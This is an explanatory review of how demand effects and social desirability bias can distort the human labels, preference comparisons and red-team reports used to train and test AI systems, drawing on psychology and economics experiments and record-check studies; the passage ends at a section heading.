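# Demand effects and social desirability bias in human judgments for AI safety

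## What are demand effects and social desirability bias, and where can they enter AI safety work?

A demand effect is a change in a person's answer caused by their belief about what the researcher, or whoever else commissioned the question, hopes or expects to find. Social desirability bias is a systematic shift in what people report, away from what they think or did and toward a perceived social norm. Psychologists described both in the mid-twentieth century as faults in laboratory experiments and personality tests. Survey researchers and economists have since studied them in many other settings.

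Demand effects and social desirability bias matter to AI safety because developers train and test AI systems partly on human judgments. Labelers, the people whom a developer pays or recruits to rate, classify or compare content, decide whether a passage is harmful or which of two chatbot answers is better. The requester, the person or organization that commissions the labels, often treats these decisions as facts about the content or about what people value. But the decisions may instead reflect a labeler's guess at what the requester wants, or a wish to appear decent.

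### Good subjects and the need for approval

The idea of a demand effect goes back to Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes looking for a task so dull that people who weren't hypnotized would refuse to do it, which would give him a baseline for the obedience of hypnotized people. In one task, participants got a stack of about 2,000 sheets and had to add neighboring digits, with 224 sums on each sheet. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Orne's group then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. People still continued for several hours, explaining the work to themselves as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate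 how compliant volunteers can be but don't measure it.

Orne thought that volunteers also wanted the study to succeed. They hoped to be a "good subject" by behaving in a way that supported the hypothesis, so they had to work out what it was. They could get clues from campus rumor, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change. Orne called these clues together the demand characteristics of the experiment.

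Orne's laboratory ran a better controlled test modeled on sensory deprivation studies, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. Its volunteers instead sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button and other trappings of a deprivation study, while a control group of ten had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, though only six of the differences were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold.

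Orne believed that people respond to such cues mostly without being aware of it, so a demand effect need not involve lying. He also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because a person who sees exactly what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction.

A review of earlier studies called *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* describes demand effects, as Orne originally conceived them, as responses to researchers' implicit preferences rather than their explicit instructions. This distinction matters in paid labeling because following the requester's written guidelines is the job. A labeler who follows guidelines she disagrees with shows no demand effect, but she does show one if she flags more than the guidelines support because she thinks the requester would like more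 flags.

Social desirability has a separate history in personality testing. Researchers usually trace the view that desirable responding is a stable personal trait to both Allen Edwards's 1957 book on the subject and the work of Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe. In *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, Crowne and Marlowe (1960) distinguished their approach from Edwards's. On their reading, he treated desirability mainly as a property of test items, with each statement having a position on a scale from undesirable to desirable. Edwards took the items for his own questionnaire from a clinical inventory, and Crowne and Marlowe objected that its scores were ambiguous, since a student who denies having fitful sleep may be trying to look good or may simply sleep well.

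They instead asked about conduct that the culture approves of but hardly anyone lives up to. Respondents earn a point for answering "true" to "I have never intensely disliked anyone" or "false" to "I like to gossip at times." They narrowed 50 candidate items to 33, using ten judges and then a trial with 76 students. They interpreted a high score as a sign of a strong need for approval. The new scale correlated only 0.35 with Edwards's among 120 students, so the two questionnaires measured rather different things. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that high scorers were also more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade in situations that had nothing to do with tests.

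Socially desirable responding is partly a trait, but survey methodologists found from the 1970s on that question wording, interview mode and the person asking also shape answers to sensitive questions. A requester controls all three, and so can do more than screen people.

### A latent answer, a norm and a report

The modern definition of social desirability bias separates the person from the situation. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review written for economists, uses a latent or "true" answer y*, a reported answer y and a perceived norm N. N is what the respondent believes a typical member of her reference group thinks one should answer, which can differ from what most people in the group do or privately think. Social desirability bias is the systematic gap between y and y* that arises when the respondent expects somebody to judge her answer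 against N.

Bursztyn and colleagues name three motives for misreporting:

- **Material cost.** An honest answer may have tangible consequences, as when a benefit claimant admits to fraud. Respondents may also shade their answers to secure future benefits or to stay on good terms with the researchers, a motive that any labeler who depends on repeat work will recognize.
- **Social image**, or how a person expects others to see them. A respondent who doubts that a survey is anonymous may hide a stigmatized view or exaggerate a virtue. Such doubts can be reasonable: on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, researchers found in 2013 that the supposedly anonymous worker number could expose personal information.
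- **Self-image**, or how a person wishes to see themselves. This one survives perfect anonymity, because the respondent is her own audience.

A demand effect is a response to what a participant thinks the researcher wants, which may or may not match what society approves of. For example, a researcher who seems to be looking for evidence of prejudice creates a demand for answers that most respondents would be embarrassed to give. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) models a participant who has a "natural" action, the one he would take if he had no wish to please the experimenter, and who departs from it based on what he infers about the experimenter's aims. The model leaves open why he wants to please. His motive could be altruism, conformity, a misguided attempt to help science or the hope of a favor in return.

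A toy model shows how the two pulls combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. Suppose that a labeler rates how harmful a message is on a scale from 0 to 100, and let D be the rating that the requester seems to want. She picks the report y that minimizes

(y − y*)² + a(y − N)² + b(y − D)²

The first term is her discomfort at departing from her own view. The weights a and b, neither of them negative, say how much she minds departing from the norm and from the requester's apparent wish. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

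y = (y* + aN + bD) / (1 + a + b)

so the report is a weighted average of what she thinks, what she believes one ought to say and what she believes the requester wants. Take y* = 40, N = 80, a = 0.25 and b = 0. The report is (40 + 20) / 1.25 = 48, eight points above her own view.

If the pull comes from the requester instead of the norm, with a = 0, b = 0.25 and D = 80, the report is again 48. A labeler who is under no pressure and thinks 48 is right would also report 48. These cases call for different remedies, but we cannot tell them apart from a single rating. The pulls can also cancel. If the norm stays at 80 with a = 0.25, but the requester seems to want few flags, with D = 20 and b = 0.5, the report is exactly 40. A project that then removed only the demand effect would push the labels back up to 48, further from what the labeler thinks.

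Participants can also know D without acting on it. In one of the experiments in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, cues changed what participants thought the hypothesis was but had no significant effect on how much money they gave away. In the toy model, this is a large change in D with b close to zero. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge the potential impact of demand effects in economics to be limited. The model does not allow for Orne's overcorrecting volunteer, who would need a negative b. It also assumes that y* exists and that everyone is answering the same question.

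### Framing, changed meaning and missing opinions

Both assumptions can fail, and the resulting errors look much like the two biases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply several decades of behavioral research to the human judgments used to train chatbots, and their distinctions also apply to harm labels.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is presented when its substance stays the same. For example, people choose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. The wording brings different considerations to mind, so people form a different view on the spot, even if they aren't trying to please a researcher or protect their reputation. In the notation above, y* changes while a and b can both be zero.

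Sometimes ratings change because labelers interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. All three can be sincere and consistent while answering different questions. This is the hardest case to distinguish from a demand effect, because the same sentence in the instructions can cause both. If a requester tells labelers that their ratings will train a filter for a children's site, and the average harm rating of a joke rises from 40 to 60, some of the rise may come from labelers who think the requester wants strictness. Some of it may be correct, because the joke is less suitable for children and the labelers have understood that they are now rating suitability for children.

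A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no settled opinion. The classic evidence is Philip Converse's 1964 work on political surveys, in which many people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random replies. In these cases there is no y* to distort. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, so the motives can overlap with those above. Repeating a question is one test that can help expose non-attitudes, but a labeler who misreads "helpful" the same way every time will pass it.

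### Where safety work asks people for judgments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". People's answers enter AI safety work mainly through these tasks and the labeling of harmful content.

In harm labeling, the simplest case, a labeler reads a post or a model's output and assigns it a category ("hate speech" or "not hate speech") or a score. The requester may use the labels to train an automatic filter or to measure how often a model produces harmful output.

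In a preference comparison, a labeler says which of two model answers is better. Such comparisons feed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out in four steps:

1. Labelers rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, for instance how harmful they are.
2. If several labelers ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
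3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a program that can score any output the language model might produce.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely go through this process only once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Errors spread in the third step, where a bias that affected a few thousand comparisons can carry over to the scores of outputs that no person has read.

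A similar pull on the scores of both answers may do no damage, because it can leave their order unchanged. The problem arises when the norm favors one answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a labeler privately gives a frank answer about drug use 60 points for quality and an evasive one 50, but believes that a responsible person would give them 30 and 80. With a = 0.25 and b = 0, she reports 54 and 56, so a shift of only six points in each score makes the evasive answer win the comparison.

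Human evaluators judge the outputs of a trained model. If they are subject to the same biases as the labelers whose choices shaped the model, they will tend to confirm the distortion those biases introduced instead of catching it.

In red-teaming, a person tries to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its failures. Bias can enter in more places here because the red-teamer both searches for failures and reports them, deciding which attacks to try, how long to persist and what to count as a failure. Red-teamers know from their role that the requester wants failures, and some of the most useful attacks may require typing things they would hate to be seen typing.

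*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that developers increasingly replace or supplement human comparisons with judgments from language models, which are cheap but have biases, such as favoring longer answers and whichever answer comes first. The paper proposes a statistical correction for systematic differences between the AI judgments and human preferences. This correction treats the human answers as the standard, so if labelers have adjusted their answers toward a norm, it will bring the AI judgments closer to those adjusted answers.

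### Why harm judgments are hard to check

The surest way to find misreporting is to compare each person's answer with a record. Norwegian researchers, for example, have matched election surveys to the official register of who voted. Bursztyn and colleagues restrict their main evidence to studies with such individual records, because totals can't show whether the people who did something are the ones who deny it. They note that some domains, including racial and xenophobic attitudes, have no such records. Judgments of harm usually don't either, since no register records a person's private opinion of whether a joke is demeaning.

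Agreement between labelers can be a misleading measure of label quality. If every labeler in the toy model perceives the same norm of 80 and gives it the weight 0.25, each report equals 0.8y* + 16. Two labelers with private ratings of 20 and 60 then report 32 and 64. Both reports are too high, but the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 32, so a project that measures quality by agreement would rate these distorted labels as better than the private ratings. Hiring more labelers does not fix this, because averaging reduces random errors but not an error that all the labelers share.

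The direction of the pull also isn't obvious in advance. One labeler's friends may expect her to condemn an ugly joke, while another's may think it prudish to object. Even without any record, a researcher can change the pressure on purpose by telling some people that one answer is expected, telling others the opposite, and comparing their answers. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth call such an instruction a demand treatment.

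## How far do people shift their answers toward what they think a researcher wants?

When researchers tell people which answer they expect, the average answer tends to move toward it by between zero and a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers differ. Using this unit lets researchers compare a shift in money given away with a shift on a rating scale. But people can move much further when a researcher asks for an answer as a favor, and sometimes they move the other way.

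Whether a shift matters depends on how the answers are used. Suppose harm ratings follow a bell curve and a project flags the 20% of items rated above a fixed cutoff. If all ratings rise by 0.13 standard deviations, the project flags 24% of items. If they rise by 0.6 standard deviations, it flags 40%.

### Bracketing the natural answer

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth give opposite demand treatments to two groups in order to bracket the natural action, undistorted by any wish to please. Write n for the average natural answer, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the average answers of people who read that the researchers expect a high or a low answer. The central assumption is that

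y⁻ ≤ n ≤ y⁺

In words, each cue moves people at least far enough to cancel any opposite pull from hints already in the study. If we also assume that people on average don't defy the cues, the average answer from people who got no cue also lies between y⁻ and y⁺. The demand effect in that average can then be at most y⁺ − y⁻.

The condition for this to work comes from a model of how a participant updates his beliefs. Put his belief on a scale from −1 (certain that the researcher wants a low answer) to +1 (certain that she wants a high one). Hints in the study alone would take him to L, and the cue alone would take him to T. Together they take him to

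(L + T) / (1 + LT)

In an invented example, a participant has L = 0.3, so he leans toward thinking that the researcher wants a high answer. A negative cue with T = −0.5 moves him to −0.2 / 0.85, or about −0.24. He now answers below his natural level, so y⁻ is a valid lower bound on n. A weaker cue with T = −0.2 moves him only to about 0.11. He still shifts his answer upward, so even the "low" group's average lies above n and the bound fails. The cue has to be more informative than whatever participants have already picked up, and researchers can't check this directly because they never observe n.

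A stronger cue is safer but gives a wider, less useful interval, so the experiments used two wordings. The weak one began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and continued with a phrase suited to the task, such as "give more" or "invest less". The strong one began "You will do us a favor if you".

The same logic covers the difference between two conditions. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth illustrate the problem with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with a stranger. Imagine someone who would naturally give $4 out of $10 whether or not the stranger knows that a choice is taking place. He guesses that the experimenter wants generosity when the stranger knows and selfishness when the stranger doesn't, so he gives $5 in one version and nothing in the other. The experimenter reports a $5 effect, and the true effect is zero. Random assignment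 doesn't protect her, because the hints come from the conditions themselves. With 1 and 0 standing for the two conditions, the bounds on the true effect are

y₁⁻ − y₀⁺ ≤ n₁ − n₀ ≤ y₁⁺ − y₀⁻

In one application, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without a bonus of one cent per 100 points. Without any cues, the bonus raised scores by 541 points. The bounds on this effect were 530 and 588 points with the weak cues, and 177 and 949 with the strong cues. Even the wider range excludes zero, so we can be confident that people worked harder for the bonus.

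The method has two limits when used on labels. First, the natural answer is free of demand effects but can still contain social desirability bias. For the labeler in the toy model who privately thinks 40 but reports 48 because of a norm, good bounds would narrow around 48. Second, the method assumes that a cue doesn't change how labelers understand the task. If they interpret "harmful" more broadly after reading that the requester expects strict ratings, the cue has changed the natural answer itself.

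### Eleven tasks and two kinds of cue

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. Roughly 16,000 were Mechanical Turk workers, and the rest came from a panel that matched the US population on age, sex, income and region. The table shows the difference between the high-cue and low-cue groups, in standard deviations, for Mechanical Turk workers who made real choices.

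| Task | Weak cues | Strong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Take money now or more of it in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Invest in a gamble with known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Invest in a gamble with unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Press keys for no bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Press keys for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Lying game | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Ultimatum game: propose a split | 0.16 | 0.68 |
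| Ultimatum game: respond to a proposal | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Trust game: send money to a partner | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Trust game: return money to a partner | 0.29 | 1.06 |

The effects average 0.13 for weak cues and about 0.6 for strong ones. These figures measure the difference between groups that got opposite cues, so the typical shift from the answer people would give without a cue is smaller, about half as large if both cues work equally well. Only the three largest weak-cue effects are clearly different from zero, and all three come from games in which someone decides how to treat another person. In the dictator game, the two groups gave an average of 38 and 32 cents out of a dollar after weak cues, and 43 and 25 cents after strong ones.

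To check roughly whether weak cues are strong enough to bound the demand that arises naturally, de Quidt and colleagues compared their dictator game with five earlier studies. Four had varied whether the experimenter could tell who gave what, and the fifth had varied whether a white foreigner was present during sessions in Sierra Leone. The effect of removing the observer ranged from a 61% fall in giving to a 22% rise, with an average fall of about 21%. In their own experiment, the gap in giving was 17% between the weak cues and 42% between the strong cues. The weak cues therefore roughly match the average study but fall well short of the two largest effects, which critics had already blamed on unusually heavy demand. The comparison is loose, because people who give less when nobody is watching may have been protecting their image when observed, without thinking about the hypothesis.

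It is less clear what the strong cues measure. After each task, participants said which result they thought the researchers wanted, and overall the weak and strong cues changed these beliefs by similar amounts. In the trust game, the weak cues changed the beliefs of people returning money more than the strong cues did. With weak cues, 67% of the high-cue group and 8% of the low-cue group thought the researchers wanted a large amount returned, compared with 39% and 22% with strong cues. Yet the strong cues changed behavior more than three times as much as the weak cues did.

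Under their model, this could be due to how certain people are about what the researcher wants, which a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. A simpler explanation is that a request for a favor gives people a reason to comply as well as information. If so, the strong cues work partly as instructions, and the 0.6 average shows how much people shift their answers when asked to. It would overstate how much they shift them when they are only guessing what the researcher wants.

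People also differ a lot in how they respond to cues. In one experiment, 999 people played a game once without a cue and then again with a strong one. In the second round, 608 moved in the requested direction, 344 didn't change, and 47 moved against the request, so the overcorrection Orne described was rare in this setting. Some of the 344 may have had no room to comply, since a person who gave nothing in the first round can't give less in the second.

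Paying people reduced their compliance in a key-pressing task. Strong cues shifted effort about 3.5 times as much among people who earned no bonus as among people who earned one. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimate that being sure the researcher wanted high effort was worth as much to participants as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the bonus. But in the investment, dictator and delayed-payment tasks, people who made hypothetical choices responded no more to cues than people who played for real money. The stakes in those tasks were only about a dollar, so larger sums might have made a difference.

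Women responded about 0.15 standard deviations more than men to strong cues, but no more than men to weak ones. The representative panel responded just as much as Mechanical Turk workers, who might have more reason to please requesters because they depend on good approval ratings from them.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether respondents who know a hypothesis will help to confirm it. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents. In one, people chose between news items from outlets with different political reputations. In another, they read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed free speech. The other three were about military action against a country developing nuclear weapons,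 welfare for unlucky or lazy recipients, and job applicants with stereotypically white or African American names.

Mummolo and Peterson randomly varied whether respondents learned nothing about a survey's purpose, got a hint, or read the hypothesis in full. In one survey they told different groups to expect opposite results and gave a plausible reason for each. About a third of uninformed respondents could pick the right hypothesis from a list afterward, and in the first survey reading the full hypothesis raised this share by 14 to 19 percentage points. But informed respondents didn't produce larger effects in the stated direction.

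A further version offered a 25-cent bonus to respondents whose answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised the effect of describing the nuclear country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. It raised the effect in the welfare experiment by five points, a borderline result. It had no detectable effect in two samples from the survey company Qualtrics, where fewer people had understood the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that respondents are largely unable to produce demand effects, but the Mechanical Turk results suggest that some people can when they understand what the researcher wants and have a reason to care.

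These results are also weaker evidence about labels than their sample size suggests, because the outcome in each case was a change in the difference between two groups. If a cue made everyone more willing to allow the rally, the difference could stay the same, and the analysis would show no demand effect. Such a uniform shift doesn't matter to an experimenter who only wants to know whether the free speech version raises support, but it would change an estimate of what share of a model's outputs is harmful.

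Mummolo and Peterson also looked for people who might work out the purpose unaided. Respondents who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of their first experiment showed an effect about six percentage points larger in the second experiment, but the standard error was four points, so the difference may be due to chance. Even if the six-point estimate is accurate, it would inflate an average effect of 18 points by only two or three.

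Lucas Woodley and colleagues at Harvard designed *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* to separate what people believe about a hypothesis from what they do about it. They recruited 2,252 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and gave them a positive cue, a negative cue or none. They first repeated the weak-cue dictator game exactly, because it was one of the few tasks with a clear effect. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the cues changed beliefs but not gifts. In the positive group, 57% thought the researchers predicted generous giving, against 7% in the negative group and 14% in the control group. Average gifts were 35, 31 and 32 cents, respectively.

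The second experiment is closer to a harm judgment. Participants imagined being a veterinarian who infects animals with deadly diseases for research that will probably save more animals in the future, and said whether they would quit. A cue suggesting that people would be more likely to quit multiplied the odds of quitting by 1.14, and the opposite cue multiplied them by 0.93. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The third experiment was designed to change participants' attitudes toward a group, measured on a 100-point scale. The cues altered the average change by less than half a point.

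These null results agree with the earlier estimates better than the title implies. Pooled over the three experiments, the positive cue moved answers up by 0.07 standard deviations and the negative cue moved them down by 0.05. The total difference is 0.12, almost the same as the 0.13 that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth call modest. In the dictator game, the difference was 4.3 cents, compared with 6.3 cents in the original. Woodley and colleagues have good evidence that weak cues don't have large effects on tasks like these, but they can't tell from their data whether there is a small effect or none.

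Experiments with strong cues are harder to reconcile. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, told people that they would do the researchers a favor by taking a higher (or lower) action than they normally would. Their participants were 236 undergraduates, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people from Prolific, who each made eight decisions about lotteries, delayed payments and donations. The positive and negative cues moved answers by these amounts from the uncued average:

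- **Undergraduates:** 0.10 standard deviations upward, which was only marginally significant, and no significant movement downward.
- **Mechanical Turk:** 0.15 upward and 0.08 downward.
- **Prolific:** 0.10 in each direction.

The distance between opposite cues online is therefore about 0.2, a third of the 0.6 that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found with strong cues. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that changes in the Mechanical Turk population between 2016 and 2020, or differences in design or quality controls, may explain the gap. The wording may also have mattered, because "take a higher action" leaves people to work out what a higher action is, while "Give more to the other participant" is a plain request. The undergraduates also took part online, in sessions that imitated laboratory procedures, so comparing them with online workers doesn't test whether being in a room with an experimenter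 makes people more compliant.

Winichakul and colleagues used the same experiment to test whether an ill-intentioned researcher could spoil a known result through these small shifts, by discouraging an action in one condition and encouraging it in the other. Among the undergraduates, matching each donation to a food bank raised the amount the food bank received from $8.92 to $17.54. There was still a gap of $6.20 when the researchers compared matched donations from students asked to give less with unmatched donations from students asked to give more. They couldn't eliminate or reverse any of the known effects in any of the three populations.

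Cues about what the researcher wants could also create an effect where none was expected. People are about equally willing to delay a payment by a week whether the earlier date is today or tomorrow, but opposite cues produced a statistically significant difference in both online samples. The larger samples were part of the reason, because they make a small shared shift easier to detect and to mistake for a real finding. A labeling project with many thousands of ratings has the same problem.

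### What an average of 0.21 leaves out

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues shifted answers toward the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). Hedges' g is the difference between group means in standard deviation units, corrected for small samples.

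The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. Someone planning a new study needs to know how far a single effect may lie from that average, which depends on two sources of variation. True effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of 0.28 (written τ), and effects within the same study differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.18 (written σ). The uncertainty of the average adds a little more. The confidence interval is 0.19 wide, or about four standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.048. Variances add, which gives

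√(0.28² + 0.18² + 0.048²) = √(0.0784 + 0.0324 + 0.0023) ≈ 0.336

Two of these units on either side of 0.21 gives an interval from −0.46 to 0.88. The published prediction interval, −0.46 to 0.89, differs because of rounding.

Only about 2% of the variance used to calculate the prediction interval comes from uncertainty about the average, so another hundred studies of the same kind would pin down the 0.21 more precisely but leave the interval almost as wide. If true effects follow a bell curve, a new one has about a 27% chance of being negative, meaning that people move away from the hypothesis, and about a 20% chance of exceeding half a standard deviation. A researcher therefore can't correct a result for demand by subtracting 0.21, because the correction would go in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

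Some negative effects may come from people who resent the hypothesis. Seetahul and Greitemeyer, whose work Woodley and colleagues review, found that habitual players of violent video games played down their own aggression when they thought researchers wanted to link such games to aggression. Labelers may also have a stake in the result, for example if they think a requester wants to prove that their community's jokes are hateful.

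However, a new study isn't a random draw from this collection. According to Woodley and colleagues, the meta-analysis covers mostly students who took part in person, and the effects were smaller online. For a weak cue in an online survey, the experiments above are a better guide than the average of 0.21. The wide interval is most useful as a warning to researchers whose setting differs from those experiments.

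### Cues about technology

Researchers in human–computer interaction have often assumed that automating experiments reduces demand effects, because participants don't meet an experimenter whose face or voice might reveal the hoped-for result. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2025) tested this assumption in two ways. In the first, people who were led to believe that they were evaluating a research-based keyboard typed better and rated it more highly. The second was a thought experiment about a virtual reality illusion in which a person feels that a virtual body is their own. The description suggested what the researchers hoped to find, and people gave answers that fitted the hypothesis even though they had not experienced the illusion.

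Neither result is purely a demand effect. Someone who believes in a keyboard may type with more confidence, which is a placebo effect and requires no wish to please. Participants in the thought experiment may have honestly guessed what the illusion would feel like. The second result is still a problem for anyone who relies on such questionnaires, because people can evidently give the expected pattern of answers without having the experience the questions are about.

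The effect on performance isn't reliable either. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people clicked back and forth between two targets, sometimes with sham AI help that they believed was real. The sham raised their expected performance but not their measured performance. When interviewers asked about deception at the end, no participant had suspected any.

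### Do cue strength and ambiguity explain the differences?

There is decent evidence that strong cues shift people's answers more than weak ones. In all 11 tasks that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth studied, the strong wording moved people more than the weak wording. But the strong cues that Winichakul and colleagues used had effects only slightly larger than the average weak cue, so cue strength can't fully explain why these findings differ. People may also shift their answers more when the task is ambiguous.

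The idea that people shift their answers more when a task is ambiguous is mostly conjecture. None of these experiments varied the ambiguity of a task while keeping the cue the same, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The virtual reality thought experiment supports the idea, since people with no experience to report followed the hints. The veterinarian's dilemma counts against it, because the question has no agreed answer and the cues still barely changed anyone's answer. So does the finding that the largest responses to weak cues came from money games with simple rules.

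What people lose by changing their natural answer may matter more than how ambiguous the question is. A person who presses keys more slowly to please a researcher loses part of her bonus, and people with a bonus responded much less to strong cues. A labeler who can't decide whether a joke deserves 45 or 55 loses almost nothing by choosing the number the requester seems to prefer. If so, answers should shift most on borderline items, but these experiments didn't test this.

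De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in their 2026 review that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that bounding works well when concerns remain. They reached the same conclusion in a 2024 handbook chapter, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, so it doesn't depend on the newest null results. They also co-wrote some of the main studies in the field, including the bounding paper and the work by Winichakul and colleagues. Their conclusion seems right for economics experiments, where good design usually means describing choices in neutral language, showing each participant only one condition, keeping decisions anonymous and attaching real money to them.

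Much of this is hard to apply to labeling. A requester can't describe harm in neutral, abstract terms when her guidelines have to define it. She can pay for labels, but she can't easily penalize someone for misreporting an opinion she has no way to check.

### From one-off surveys to repeated paid labeling

The people in these experiments resemble labelers in some ways, since many do small online tasks for money and need requesters to approve their work. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rating above 95%, while Woodley and colleagues set the threshold at 99%. These workers had a long record of giving requesters what they wanted, yet weak cues moved their answers only slightly. This is the best reason to doubt that labelers routinely change their answers to match what they guess the requester wants.

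Labelers have different incentives, though. Most study participants answered for a single session, and neither their pay nor their chance of future work depended on agreeing with the researcher. A labeler may hope for months of work from the same requester. The closest experimental parallel is the 25-cent bonus for supporting a hypothesis, which had a clear effect in one of the two experiments on Mechanical Turk. A project that pays or retains labelers according to how often they match the requester's answers similarly gives them good reason to predict those answers instead of reporting what they think.

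Labelers also have more time than experiment participants to learn what the requester wants. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents couldn't identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier, and people can't act on a cue they didn't notice. Someone who works with the same guidelines for weeks and sees which of her labels are corrected will form a much clearer picture. This could make demand effects larger, but routine could make them smaller if people settle into habits and stop thinking about the requester. We can't learn from single-session experiments which of these happens.

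Responding to the requester's wishes isn't always an error. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority such as an employer. If employees normally respond to what they think their employer wants, the measurement should include that response. Similarly, a requester who wants labelers to apply her company's content policy may be glad if they guess what she would say about cases the policy doesn't cover. But if she wants to know what the labelers themselves find harmful, those guesses will bias the data.

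## How far do people misreport to look acceptable?

People often hide conduct that would embarrass them or get them into trouble. Researchers who compared answers with records found that 18% of women who smoked during pregnancy denied it, and 85% of Ugandan firms that evaded tax denied doing so. People change their stated opinions much less. Students who thought their peers might see their answers shifted them toward the locally acceptable view by about 0.13 standard deviations.

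### Checking answers against records

If researchers have a record of what each person did, they can calculate two error rates. Among people who did something, the false negative rate is the share who deny it. Among people who didn't do it, the false positive rate is the share who claim they did.

Comparing the rates of false denial and false confession helps to separate social desirability bias from carelessness. Suppose that 10% of respondents pay no attention and answer yes or no at random. Half of their answers will be wrong, so 5% of tax evaders will deny evading and 5% of honest taxpayers will confess to it. Social desirability bias instead makes the false denial rate higher than the false confession rate, because evaders have a reason to deny what they did and honest taxpayers have no reason to confess. For something admirable, such as voting, the pattern should reverse.

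Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that report both rates for direct questions:

| Behavior | Did it but denied it | Didn't do it but claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 90% | 0% |
| Business tax evasion, Uganda | 85% | 5% |
| Smoking, female soldiers | 33% | 2% |
| Cheating in an online dice game | 29% | 1% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 18% | 1% |
| Voting, New Zealand 2017 | 0% | 29% |
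| Voting, UK 2017 | 2% | 27% |
| Voting, Norway 1969–2021 | 1% | 26% |
| Completing higher education, Norway | 4% | 12% |
| Covid vaccination, Québec | 2% | 8% |

In every row, people make the flattering error more often than the unflattering one. Forgetting can't explain this, since people who forgot going to the polls would wrongly say they hadn't voted, and hardly anyone does. A firm is also unlikely to forget that it evades tax. But some of the milder errors may be honest. A regular voter who missed one election may misremember it, and if a registry is missing someone's vaccination, their truthful answer looks false.

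Overall accuracy can hide this pattern. In Norway, 14% of respondents hadn't voted, and 26% of these nonvoters claimed they had. About 1% of voters also answered wrongly, so the total share of wrong answers was about 0.14 × 0.26 + 0.86 × 0.01, or 4.5%. Survey and register agreed in 96% of cases because most people had voted and could say so without embarrassment. In Uganda, 43% of firms evaded tax, but only 15% of these firms admitted it. With 5% of the other firms also reporting evasion, the total share reporting it was about 0.43 × 0.15 + 0.57 × 0.05, or 9%, which underestimates evasion by almost a factor of five.

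These studies aren't a random sample of survey questions. Researchers are more likely to go to the trouble of obtaining records when they already suspect misreporting, and several of the topics carry legal penalties. Penalties can't be the only reason for lying, though, since the highest denial rate comes from a game. (That 90% is an estimate, because the researchers could observe cheating in this game only in the group as a whole.)

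### Does it matter whether someone is listening?

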